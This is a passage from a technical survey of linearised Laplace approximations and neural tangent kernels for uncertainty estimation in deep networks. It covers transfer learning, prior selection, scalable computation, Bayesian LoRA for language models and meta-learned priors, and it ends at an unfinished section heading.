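Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, start from weights θ̂ that minimise a training loss plus the penalty ½λ‖θ‖². This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and λ is called the prior precision. They approximate the posterior as MacKay did, but without the network's own second derivatives, and prove that the resulting Gaussian is exactly the posterior of a linear model whose features are the derivatives in the Jacobian at θ̂. With the squared error,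 the linear model's labels are

ỹ = J(x)θ̂ + y − f(x;θ̂)

The adjustment only rearranges terms. The linearised network predicts f(x;θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂), and subtracting the terms without θ from both the prediction and the label leaves J(x)θ as the prediction. In function space, this model is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/λ, the empirical NTK at the trained weights divided by the prior precision λ.

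The theorem holds at any width. It also avoids the mismatch between K and Θ in ensembles of trained networks, because it approximates a Bayesian posterior rather than describing what gradient descent does to random functions. As with MacKay's error bars, the mean prediction is the trained network's prediction. Antorán's thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), presents this as an advantage over other Bayesian methods for deep networks, since adding the error bars does not reduce accuracy.

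Khan and colleagues extend the result to networks that are still being trained. They study an algorithm that maintains a Gaussian distribution over the weights and resembles RMSprop, a common form of gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight. Each step is equivalent to conditioning a Gaussian process whose prior comes from the previous step.

Their experiments are mostly illustrations. They removed part of a one-dimensional dataset, and the Gaussian process gave wider error bars in the gap than sampling the network's weights from an uncorrelated Gaussian. For 300 handwritten digits, the kernel of a small trained network was larger between images of the same digit. Images of the same digit look alike, so a fixed kernel would show some of this pattern too. On CIFAR-10, where their network reached only 68% accuracy, the estimated uncertainty about the function was much lower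 than the estimated label noise. They read this as a sign that the model was too inflexible and that its errors had been counted as noise.

### Moving a trained network to a new task

Maddox and colleagues use the trained kernel for transfer learning, in which a network trained on a source task helps with a target task that has fewer data. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network on the source task to get θ̂.
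2. Compute the Jacobian at θ̂ for the inputs of the target task.
3. Condition the Gaussian process with kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ on the target task's labels.

The usual alternative, fine-tuning, continues gradient descent on the new data and can get stuck in a poor local solution. The linearised method only has to solve a linear system after the source task. It sets σ² to the network's mean squared error on that task.

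In one test, they trained a network on 2,000 points from a 2012 map of malaria infection rates in Nigeria, then conditioned on points from the 2016 map. The error on the remaining 2016 points fell as they conditioned on more points. When they retrained only the network's last layer, the error stopped falling early, and reaching a comparable error took about six times as many passes through the data.

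In another test, the task was to predict the rotation angle of face photographs, with 20 people in the source task and 20 others in the target task. The linearised network had the lowest error at every amount of context data, with the largest lead when there was little. On sine curves, a tanh network did about as well as a squared exponential kernel whose hyperparameters came from the source task. With ReLU activations, the predictive variance was jagged, as one would expect because functions drawn from a ReLU network's NTK are rough.

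For classification, they first tested how well networks perform after linearisation. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, linearised them at the trained weights, and fitted the linearised versions to the same images. The 56-layer linearised network reached about 92% accuracy, close to that of the full network. The best kernel computed from an infinitely wide untrained network reached about 89%, with a different architecture. This is good evidence that training improves the kernel. But the linearised networks were more overconfident than the full ones, a poor result for a method meant to estimate uncertainty.

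Transfer between image tasks worked less well. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels, a classifier on the output features got 62.9% of the labels right. Using the Jacobian of all layers raised this to 72.7%. Most of that gain came from the top layer, whose Jacobian alone gave 70.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.3%.

The kernel also has to come from a network trained on a relevant source task. In one experiment, 25 small networks were trained on one half of MNIST, 25 on the other half, and 25 on pictures of clothing, and their Jacobians were compared on the same 5,000 images of digits. The Jacobians of the two groups trained on digits were similar to each other but not to those of the group trained on clothing.

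### Predicting with the linearised network

The covariance in the Laplace approximation requires the second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights. For one example and one output, the negative of this matrix is

J(x)ᵀΛJ(x) − rH(x)

H(x) holds the second derivatives of the network's output, and r and −Λ are the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to that output. In regression, r = (y − f)/σ² and Λ = 1/σ². The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation drops the term with H because that term takes a lot of computation and can make the matrix unusable as an inverse covariance.

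Dropping this term would be justified if r were zero everywhere, but then the network would fit every label perfectly, which usually means overfitting. It would also be justified if H were zero, as it is for any model that is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, therefore treat the approximation as a change of model. The matrix JᵀΛJ only approximates the curvature of the real network, but it is the exact curvature of the network linearised at θ̂, which has the same outputs there and so the same Λ. A posterior computed from this matrix belongs to the linearised network, and they conclude that the predictions should come from that network too.

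Earlier work had often drawn weights from this posterior and put them into the real network. The two-weight network shows how this can fail. With the label 1.2 at x = 1 and noise variance 0.1, the trained weights are about (1.386, 1.197), and b has a posterior standard deviation of 0.90. About 9% of the draws have a negative b, which flips the curve and makes the real network's output at x = 1 negative. Under the same distribution of weights, the linearised network's output at x = 1 has mean 1.15 and standard deviation 0.30.

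Immer and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale when they compared the predictions on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In this table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The detection score again measures how well the uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Detection score, CIFAR-10 |
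|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 91.4% | 80.9% | 0.066 | 0.79 |
| Posterior samples in the real network | 84.4% | 21.7% | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| Posterior samples in the linearised network | 92.3% | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian process with the same kernel, 3,200 training images | 91.4% | 81.0% | 0.017 | 0.82 |

Sampling the real network reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 22%, where guessing would give 10%. An earlier method had reached 80.8% by artificially shrinking the posterior covariance, an adjustment that linearised predictions did not need.

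Linearisation has a less consistent advantage over the trained network alone. On CIFAR-10 the linearised samples were better than the trained network at flagging unfamiliar images but slightly worse calibrated. Only the Gaussian process was much better calibrated. The authors attribute this to its use of all the correlations between weights, whereas the sampled versions used a compressed covariance. On each of eight small classification datasets, linearised predictions gave the correct labels higher probability than samples from the real network did. They beat the trained network alone on only three, and on a digits dataset they were much worse, with an average loss of 0.250 against 0.094.

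A more recent comparison also suggests that the linearised network is usually the safer choice. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) fitted a small network to noisy points from a sine curve. They tested 16 combinations of curvature approximation and prior-tuning method, and linearised predictions had the lower loss in 14. Both exceptions used a covariance without correlations between weights.

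### Classification

In classification, a function converts the network's output scores into class probabilities. With two classes and one score f, the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The labels don't have Gaussian errors, so even the linearised network has no closed-form posterior.

The usual remedy is a second Laplace approximation, this time to the posterior of the linearised model. It finds the peak and matches the curvature there. At a query x\*, the score then has mean f(x\*;θ̂) and variance

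k(x\*,x\*) − k(x\*,X)[k(X,X) + Λ⁻¹]⁻¹k(X,x\*)

This is the regression formula with a separate noise variance for each example. For two classes, Λ = p(1 − p), so an example that the network classifies with near certainty counts as a very noisy observation and hardly narrows the error bars.

Suppose the score at x has prior mean 0 and variance 4, and we observe a single label at x, class 1. The posterior peaks at f = 1.04, where p = 0.74 and Λ = 0.19. The adjusted label of Khan and colleagues is 2.40, with noise variance 5.19. Conditioning the prior on this label with that noise gives mean 1.04 and variance 2.26, the same as the Laplace approximation.

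Even then, computing the probability of class 1 requires averaging p over the Gaussian for f, and this average has no closed form. Computed numerically, it is 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the exact Bayesian answer under this prior and label, and 0.74 from using the peak alone. With more classes, as Weber and colleagues describe, software either samples the scores and averages the resulting probabilities or uses an analytic approximation to that average.

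Variational inference, the main alternative to the second Laplace approximation, chooses a Gaussian posterior by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Maddox and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 and saw little difference, but they predicted with the mean weights in one case and a single posterior sample in the other. Their test therefore provides little evidence about which method gives better uncertainty.

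### Does this use the data twice?

A prior is supposed to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. A kernel computed at trained weights already depends on the labels, so conditioning the prior it defines on those same labels seems to count them twice.

In the Laplace approximation, the prior does not depend on the labels, even though the trained kernel does. The prior is a Gaussian over the weights with variance 1/λ, and the likelihood enters once. The Taylor expansion only approximates that likelihood, and the approximation should be most accurate where the posterior is concentrated. The Gaussian process with the trained kernel is a way of computing the resulting posterior. If the network were linear in its weights, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere, and every expansion point would give the same posterior.

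The posterior from linearising around trained weights is only as good as the local approximation, which leaves out the possibility that the network could have learned quite different features. For example, if 100 labels are pure noise and a model picks the best of 1,000 random features to explain them, the chosen feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.34 with the labels, more than three standard errors from zero. An error bar computed for that feature alone will suggest a real effect. A full posterior would also give weight to the other 999 features and to there being no effect. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, note that no general theory guarantees that Laplace posteriors are accurate globally, and recommend interpreting them as local descriptions of uncertainty around one solution.

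The reply doesn't work for someone who treats the Gaussian process as a model in its own right, because its prior covariance then depends on the labels. The remedy is to get θ̂ from different data. The malaria and face experiments did this by taking their kernels from the source task and the conditioning labels from the target task. The CIFAR-10 experiment with residual networks used the same training images for the kernel and the conditioning. Its test accuracy is still a fair measurement, but its posterior variance is open to the objection.

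### Choosing the prior variance

The prior precision λ sets the width of the error bars wherever the data are sparse. Trying values on held-out data is one way to choose it, and Immer and colleagues did this. The marginal likelihood needs only the training data. For the Laplace approximation with P weights, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

log p(y | X, θ̂) − ½ log|C + λI| + (P/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖²

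where C is the sum of JᵀΛJ over the training examples. If C has eigenvalues μᵢ, the two middle terms add up to −½ Σ log(1 + μᵢ/λ), a charge for every direction in weight space that the data narrow down. A small λ means a broad prior and a large charge. A large λ makes the last term expensive. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero balances them:

λ‖θ̂‖² = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)

Each term on the right-hand side is near 1 if μᵢ is much larger than λ and near 0 if it is much smaller, so the sum counts the directions that the data determine. For two weights with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 and ‖θ̂‖² = 4, the sum is about 1.03 and λ is about 0.26.

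Khan and colleagues tested choosing hyperparameters by marginal likelihood on 100 artificial data points and on a dataset of 1,599 red wines, with networks of 20 units per hidden layer. As they weakened the penalty on the weights, the training error kept falling, but the marginal likelihood peaked near the setting with the lowest test error. On the wine data, maximising the marginal likelihood also gave a good noise variance and a good width, though they tuned one quantity at a time. They say the result needs to be confirmed on larger networks.

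On the sine curve used by Weber and colleagues, the marginal likelihood was a less reliable guide. With the full covariance and the noise variance also tuned, maximising the marginal likelihood gave a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.51 from tuning the predictive loss directly. With a low-rank approximation to the curvature, the losses were 0.51 and 0.50. Weber and colleagues say that tuning the predictive loss often works better, but the marginal likelihood takes less computation because it avoids inverting matrices and computing predictions.

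### Networks that have not reached a minimum

The formula for the marginal likelihood assumes that θ̂ minimises the penalised training loss. Deep networks rarely reach this minimum, because people train them with noisy gradients and stop after a fixed time. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects the choice of λ in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*.

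If θ̂ is not a minimum, the linearised network's own posterior peaks at different weights. In the two-weight example linearised at (1, 1), the posterior mean was (1.390, 1.215). The term ‖θ̂‖² is then the squared length of the wrong weight vector. The correction keeps the Jacobian at θ̂ but trains the linearised network to its own minimum, which is a convex problem, and uses those weights in the formula. Immer and colleagues had already tried a similar refinement to improve predictions. It cut the loss on the digits dataset from 0.250 to 0.150, but raised it by more than 0.05 on two of the other seven datasets.

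A more basic problem is that the penalised loss has no minimum when the network has normalisation layers, which are standard in image classifiers. These layers rescale the inputs to each neuron to a fixed mean and variance, so multiplying a normalised layer's incoming weights by any positive constant c leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the penalty on those weights by c². Shrinking the weights therefore always lowers the penalised loss.

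Rescaling also changes the kernel, because multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c multiplies the derivatives with respect to them by 1/c. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the layer's contribution to the prior variance without changing the network's predictions. Giving each normalised layer its own prior precision removes the dependence on this arbitrary scale, since dividing that precision by c² restores both the kernel and the penalty. Maximising the marginal likelihood makes this adjustment automatically. A single precision shared by all layers can't do so, because c can differ between layers.

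### A prior that ignores rescaling

ReLU networks without normalisation can be rescaled in a similar way, one neuron at a time. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, αh) = α·max(0, h). Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the standard procedure gives different answers for networks that differ only by this rescaling.

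Their simplest case is f(x) = c·max(0, ax), with one training input at x = 1 and noise variance 1. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives λ = 0.41 at (a, c) = (1, 1) and λ = 0.11 at (3, 1/3), although both settings define the same function. From the first setting to the second, the prior standard deviation of the output at x = 1 rises from 2.2 to 9.2, and the posterior variance rises from 0.83 to 0.99.

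Pal and Rai's remedy is to rescale every neuron to a standard form before fitting anything. If s is the size of a neuron's incoming weights and t that of its outgoing weights, the standard form satisfies

s^(1−γ) = t^γ

for a chosen γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the two sizes are equal. All rescaled copies of a network reach the same standard form, so they get the same λ and the same error bars. In the original coordinates, this amounts to giving each weight its own prior variance, which changes with the weight's scale. The marginal likelihood can choose γ as well.

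One experiment used 20 randomly rescaled copies of a single network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Under the standard procedure, the selected λ varied by a factor of 4.1, and the probability assigned to a class differed by up to 0.26 between copies. With the standard form, the largest difference was about 0.000001.

However, random rescalings exaggerate the practical problem. At a true minimum of the penalised loss, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, because that makes the penalty smallest. When Pal and Rai retrained the network, the standard deviation of log λ was 0.016, compared with 0.356 for the rescaled copies.

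Some networks are badly scaled after ordinary training. Pal and Rai trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found the standard Laplace approximation badly underconfident, averaging 53% confidence at 77% accuracy. Selecting γ by marginal likelihood gave 0.5 every time, which raised average confidence to 64% and cut the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130. In residual networks, they could apply the method only to the last layer, because normalisation layers prevent neurons elsewhere from being rescaled freely. Those networks were already well scaled, and their predictions hardly changed.

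The dependence on scale can also mislead a comparison between architectures. When two CIFAR-10 networks were rescaled to the standard form, the marginal likelihood was higher for the one of width 64 than for the one of width 128. Pal and Rai then rescaled the neurons of the narrow network strongly and those of the wide one mildly. The standard marginal likelihood was higher for the wide network in all 400 pairings, although the rescaling had not changed either network's predictions.

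## Computing the predictions for large networks, 2020 to 2026

The linearised network's predictions have exact formulas, but for a large network the matrices in them can be too big to store. With 10,000 context points and a network with 10 outputs and 10 million weights, the Jacobian has 100,000 rows, one for each output at each context point, and 10 million columns, one for each weight. Its 10¹² entries take 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The kernel matrix for all pairs of rows has 10¹⁰ entries and takes 40 gigabytes. Factorising it, the usual way to solve the equations, takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

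A processor that sustains 10¹³ operations a second would finish the factorisation in half a minute. Filling in the matrix would take nearly three hours, because each entry is a dot product of two rows of 10 million numbers and all the entries together need about 10¹⁷ operations. The weight-space formulas are impractical here because their matrix would take 400 terabytes.

With ten times as many context points, the kernel matrix takes a hundred times the memory to store and a thousand times the work to factorise. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it would take about 6 million terabytes. Some methods aim for the exact answer without building the matrix. Others approximate the answer, which makes the error bars wider or narrower depending on what they leave out.

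### Solving the equations without the matrix

The posterior mean requires solving [k(X,X) + σ²I]α = r, where r holds the residuals. Conjugate gradients is an algorithm that solves such equations by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, so it never needs the individual entries. With Σ = I and J short for J(X), the product with a vector u is

J(Jᵀu) + σ²u

Automatic differentiation computes Jᵀu with a backward pass, as in ordinary training, and then multiplies the result by J with a similar amount of computation. Each step takes about as long as one or two passes over the context data, and only a few vectors need to stay in memory.

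The number of conjugate gradient steps depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of k(X,X) + σ²I. After t steps the error is at most 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵗ times its initial size. If κ is 10,000, cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about 380 steps. It usually takes fewer, because a few large eigenvalues tend to dominate the kernel. A smaller noise variance σ² raises κ and slows the method down.

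Maddox and colleagues used three backward passes per step, regardless of the number of context points. With five-layer networks of about 800,000 weights and up to 100,000 context points, they computed means and variances in under five minutes on one GPU. For the weight-space form, they also wrote a faster routine that moves the weights slightly in a direction v, measures the resulting change in the network's predictive distribution, and backpropagates that change to get a multiple of JᵀJv. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers, this was typically about 30 times as fast as the standard routine, with a relative error of around 0.001.

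Variances take more work than means because each query output needs its own linear solve, unless the software reuses earlier computations. If conjugate gradients starts from zero and stops early, it underestimates the amount to subtract from the prior variance, so the error bars are too wide.

### Faster kernels

People who want the kernel matrix itself can compute its entries more efficiently. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) introduced *Neural Tangents*, a Python library that computes the NNGP kernel and the analytic NTK for an architecture the user specifies. It then computes the infinitely wide network's predictions, either for Bayesian inference or for training by gradient descent. The kernels come from formulas like the layer-by-layer recursion, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of weights. The library also has tools for finite networks, and it spreads computations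 over several processors with a nearly proportional speed-up. But the analytic kernel doesn't reflect anything a network learned in training, and solving the equations exactly still takes time proportional to n³.

For the empirical NTK, most of the saving comes from the structure of the derivatives. In a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the derivative of an output with respect to the weights is a table of a million numbers. This table is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient g from the layers above. The dot product of two such tables is therefore (a·a′)(g·g′), which takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) derives general rules from this kind of structure and achieves speed-ups of orders of magnitude on ImageNet classifiers. The entries are exact, so this reduces the three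 hours in the example but not the 40 gigabytes.

### Posterior samples by optimisation

Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, replaced the matrix computations with ordinary optimisation. To draw one sample from the linearised network's posterior:

1. Draw a weight change δ₀ from the prior and a noise vector ε from N(0, σ²I).
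2. Find the δ that minimises ‖Jδ − ε‖²/(2σ²) + ½(δ − δ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(δ − δ₀).
3. Add J(x\*)δ to the trained network's output at the query.

The minimiser has exactly the posterior covariance. For example, with one weight, a derivative of 1, and prior and noise variances of 1, the minimiser is (δ₀ + ε)/2. Its variance is ½, which matches the posterior formula. Randomised priors and Bayesian deep ensembles use the same method, but here it is applied to an exactly linear model.

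Random noise is hard to fit, so gradients from small batches are erratic. Antorán and colleagues rewrite the loss so that the noise ε appears only in the penalty term, which doesn't involve the data batches. The minimiser is unchanged, and the gradients vary less at the start of the optimisation. They also use the samples to estimate how many directions in weight space the data determine, which is needed to choose the prior precision λ. To handle normalisation layers, they scale each weight's prior by the size of its derivatives, and a single λ is then enough.

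They applied the method to networks with 11 million weights on CIFAR-100 and about 25 million on ImageNet, and to a network with 2 million weights that reconstructs medical-style scans of 251,000 pixels. Each sample needs one Jacobian-vector product per query, whereas the explicit covariance needs a backward pass for each of ImageNet's 1,000 outputs. But the relative error of a variance estimated from k samples is about √(2/k), or 35% for 16 samples. The variances are also too large if the optimisation starts at δ₀ and stops early.

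### Simplifying the posterior precision

The other methods replace the weight-space matrix A = Σ⁻¹ + σ⁻²JᵀJ with something smaller. The network f = a·tanh(bx) from the earlier sections shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the variance of the function after one label at x = 1, with noise variance 0.1 and the network linearised at (1, 1):

| Treatment of the weights | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 2 |
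|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.088 | 0.214 |
| Diagonal of A only | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| Low-rank: best-determined direction, prior variance elsewhere | 0.088 | 0.214 |
| Last layer only (b fixed) | 0.085 | 0.137 |
| Last layer with added NTK features | 0.088 | 0.142 |
| Best-determined direction only | 0.088 | 0.097 |

Keeping only the diagonal of A requires storing just one number per weight but drops all the correlations between weights. Here it makes the error bar too wide at the observed input and too narrow away from it, the opposite of what is needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

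Kronecker factoring keeps the correlations within each layer in compressed form. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the exact block of A has 10¹² entries. Each training example contributes a Kronecker product of two matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from its gradients. The approximation sums the input matrices and the gradient matrices separately, then multiplies the two totals, so it stores only two million entries. It drops the correlations between layers and the association between inputs and gradients across examples, and the resulting error can be positive or negative. In the tanh network, each layer has one weight, so Kronecker factoring gives the same answer as the diagonal approximation.

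A low-rank approximation keeps the leading eigenvectors of σ⁻²JᵀJ, which the Lanczos algorithm finds using only matrix-vector products. All other directions keep their prior variance. Because this ignores some of the information in the data, the approximate variance is never below the exact one. The two are equal in the table because a single label reduces the variance in only one direction.

On the sine curve that Weber and colleagues used, tuning the hyperparameters for predictive loss gave a loss of 2.58 with the diagonal, about 0.5 with the full matrix or the low-rank version, and 0.45 when only the last layer was treated as uncertain. A cruder posterior can therefore still predict better on a small problem.

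### Last layers and sub-networks

Gillis and Trappenberg note that most practical Laplace variants cover only the last layer's weights. The network is already linear in those weights, so with r last-layer features the matrix is only r × r. But these variants treat the other weights as known exactly, which lowers the variance. In the wide ReLU example, the posterior variance was 0.629 for the last layer alone and 1.556 for all layers.

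The same thing happens for any subset of the weights, because the variance can be written as

J(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ = the maximum of (J(x)v)²/(vᵀAv) over all directions v in weight space

Fixing some weights rules out some directions, so the maximum can only fall or stay the same. Raha and colleagues prove that every sub-network method also underestimates the variance averaged over inputs like the training ones, and that adding weights to the sub-network never makes the underestimate worse.

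Their Gradient-Laplace method keeps the k weights whose derivatives have the largest average square over a reference dataset. With 10,000 examples and k = 1,000, building the matrix for one output takes about 10¹⁰ operations. Greedy-Laplace starts with 2k candidates and picks k of them one at a time, adjusting for correlations with those already picked. They prove that Gradient-Laplace beats other selection rules under certain conditions, but the proof concerns inputs like the training data. A weight that matters only for unfamiliar inputs has small derivatives on familiar ones, so Gradient-Laplace would probably fix it and miss the uncertainty it causes.

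Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, allow combinations of weights instead of single ones. For a given set of inputs, they prove that there is a unique best subspace of each dimension. In their experiments it gave a close match to the full linearised covariance with under 1% as many dimensions as weights. Finding it requires the full covariance, so it mainly serves as a benchmark. They also give a practical approximation, which in many cases did better than choosing a subset of weights. Since every subspace gives too little variance, one can compare two of them without knowing the exact answer, and the one with the larger total variance is closer. (Another way to get a small matrix is to choose a prior covariance Σ of low rank, as Park and colleagues do by learning it from many tasks.)

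### Adding NTK features to the last layer

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, try to recover the missing variance while keeping the small matrix. Let h(x) be the r last-layer features and g(x) the derivatives with respect to all the earlier weights. The method has two steps:

1. Use least squares on the training data to find the matrix M for which g(x) ≈ M h(x).
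2. Run the usual last-layer calculation, but with prior covariance I + MᵀM in place of I.

The larger prior covariance represents the uncertainty in the earlier layers, and the variance is never lower than that of an ordinary last layer. With 10,000 context points and 512 features, the second step takes about 3 × 10⁹ operations. Using a random subset of the data reduces the computation further, and the error bound depends on the size of the subset, not of the full dataset.

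The method's weak point is its assumption that last-layer features predict the other derivatives. Two inputs with the same last-layer features get the same variance, even if the earlier layers distinguish them. In the table, the extra features raise the variance at x = 2 only from 0.137 to 0.142, while the exact value is 0.214. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the gap to the full NTK posterior in terms of the error of the least-squares fit. They also found that a few large eigenvalues dominate the NTK in their networks, but they note that this doesn't guarantee that the last layer captures the corresponding directions.

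In their benchmarks, the method had a lower loss than an ordinary Bayesian last layer on all five small regression datasets, for example 3.10 against 3.39 on concrete strength. Using 40% of the data barely changed the results. In a bandit problem, where an agent has to explore to find a rare high reward, the method cut the regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing best) from 55.8 to 21.8 on the hardest setting. The largest test was a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.029. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and averages several predictions, had a lower error, 0.013.

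### Active subspaces

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, also find the leading eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, but they fix the weights in every other direction. On a network with 2,701 weights, their matrix-vector products agreed with the explicit matrix to about 10⁻⁸. The data determine the weights best along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the method discards the more uncertain directions. This is why the last row of the table has the lowest variance at x = 2.

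On a curve with noise of standard deviation 0.1, they used the linearised network and up to 50 directions. Their 95% intervals covered about 75% of held-out points with 100 training points and about 40% with 1,000. They attribute this to the standard Bayesian posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. However, the intervals appear to leave out the observation noise, which would explain most of the shortfall. With P = 50, the bound σ²P/n from Williams and colleagues (1995) limits the typical standard deviation of the function to about 0.07 for 100 points and 0.02 for 1,000. Even if centred on the true curve, intervals extending two such standard deviations either side would cover only about 84% and 35% of the noisy labels. An exact posterior would have much the same problem, so the test is weak evidence of how good the subspace is.

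Their preferred remedy is to divide the data's contribution to the posterior by the number of training points, so that the error bars no longer shrink as data accumulate. They choose the number of directions so that the intervals reach the target coverage on held-out data, and draw samples from the real network instead of the linearised one. On the concrete dataset, with a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough for 90% coverage, whereas 50 directions with the standard scaling gave only about 60%.

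The result is a calibrated band but no longer a Bayesian posterior for the original model, and the new scaling can perturb the network too much. The largest network tested has 1.6 million weights and generates molecules as strings of characters. Unperturbed, it produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. With the new scaling, the number of valid molecules fell to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard scaling left it almost unchanged.

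### Language models

Language models have billions of weights, which makes all of these methods impractical for the full network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train. It fixes the pretrained weight matrices and adds a product (α/r)UV to each selected matrix, where U has r columns, V has r rows, r is small, and α is a scaling constant. Fine-tuning changes only U and V.

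Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the linearised Laplace approximation to the weights that LoRA adds. They used LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, with about 6 million in the adapters. Some of the adapters' Kronecker factors were still too large, at 4,096 × 4,096, which is about the size of the matrices that LoRA is meant to avoid. They stored a low-rank version of the factors instead and never built the full ones.

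They fine-tuned on six sets of common-sense questions with fixed answers. On one, the small version of Winogrande, the fine-tuned model's calibration error was 31.2%. Treating only the last layer's adapter as uncertain reduced it to 22.8%, and treating all the adapters as uncertain reduced it to 2.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. Diagonal curvature gave no consistent improvement, so the correlations within layers seem to matter.

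Temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by one number fitted on held-out data, also gives much of the gain. When Yang and colleagues set aside data for this, the calibration error on the same task was 12.8% with temperature scaling and 7.8% with the Laplace method. On another task, temperature scaling was better, at 4.6% against 7.5%. With the Laplace method, one can choose the prior from the training data alone, which helps when there is too little data to set any aside.

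*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reaches the largest scale so far, comparing the memory use and speed of different methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The Laplace method needed far more memory than the others, and the gap grew with model size. These figures are for making predictions, whereas the extra memory of only 1–5% that Yang and colleagues reported was for fine-tuning and collecting the curvature. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that each prediction requires backpropagating through the model to build the covariance.

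Samplawski and colleagues also found that the method performed inconsistently across datasets. When they used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, the method did worse than the other Bayesian methods. They suspect the small training sets gave a poor estimate of the curvature. For an 8-billion-weight model, the Bayesian methods as a group improved on ordinary fine-tuning when there were few training examples, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

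The prior on the adapters also has to account for U and V being multiplied together. If every entry has prior variance 1/λ, the variance of the adapter's output is proportional to 1/(rλ²), where r is the rank, so keeping it constant across ranks requires λ ∝ 1/√r. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) sets the prior this way. The variance of the linearised predictions scales differently, because linearising at the trained U and V drops the product of their changes. In directions where the prior dominates, this variance is proportional to 1/(rλ), provided the scale of the trained U and V doesn't depend on the rank. With λ ∝ 1/√r, increasing the rank from 8 to 32 therefore halves the variance of the linearised predictions, even though the prior variance of the adapter's output stays the same.

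## Learning the prior from many tasks, 2018 to 2026

Most methods described so far give the weights a simple prior, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance, and tune at most a few scale factors. One dataset rarely contains enough information to learn much more. But people often have data from many related tasks, such as recordings of many drivers or measurements from robots with slightly different bodies. Each task is one function, and together the tasks show which functions are plausible. Meta-learning methods learn a prior from such a collection, then condition it on a few context points from a new task.

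This also avoids using the data twice, because the labels that shape the prior come from other tasks. The transfer method of Maddox and colleagues has the same advantage, but it takes its kernel from a single source task, so it can't capture how tasks differ.

### A family of sine curves

A family of sine curves is a common first test of these methods. In the version that Park and colleagues use, each task is a function

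f(x) = a sin(x + c) + 1

where the amplitude a is uniform between 0.1 and 5, and the phase c is uniform between 0 and π. A trigonometric identity turns this into 1 + p sin x + q cos x, with p = a cos c and q = a sin c, so the family is linear in two features. Across tasks, p has mean 0 and variance 4.25, q has mean 1.62 and variance 1.62, and their covariance is zero. The Gaussian process with the same mean and covariance as the family has

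m(x) = 1 + 1.62 cos x

k(x,x′) = 4.25 sin x sin x′ + 1.62 cos x cos x′

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a new task has the label 3 at x = 0. At x = π, half a wavelength away, the prediction moves from −0.62 to −1.00 and its standard deviation falls from 1.27 to 0.05. At x = π/2, the prediction doesn't change and its standard deviation stays at 2.06. A second label at π/2 would determine the rest of the curve. Under the squared exponential kernel from the first section, the label at 0 would give almost no information about the value at π.

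Here the right features follow from the formula for the family. Meta-learning has to find them from examples.

### Learning a prior for the last layer

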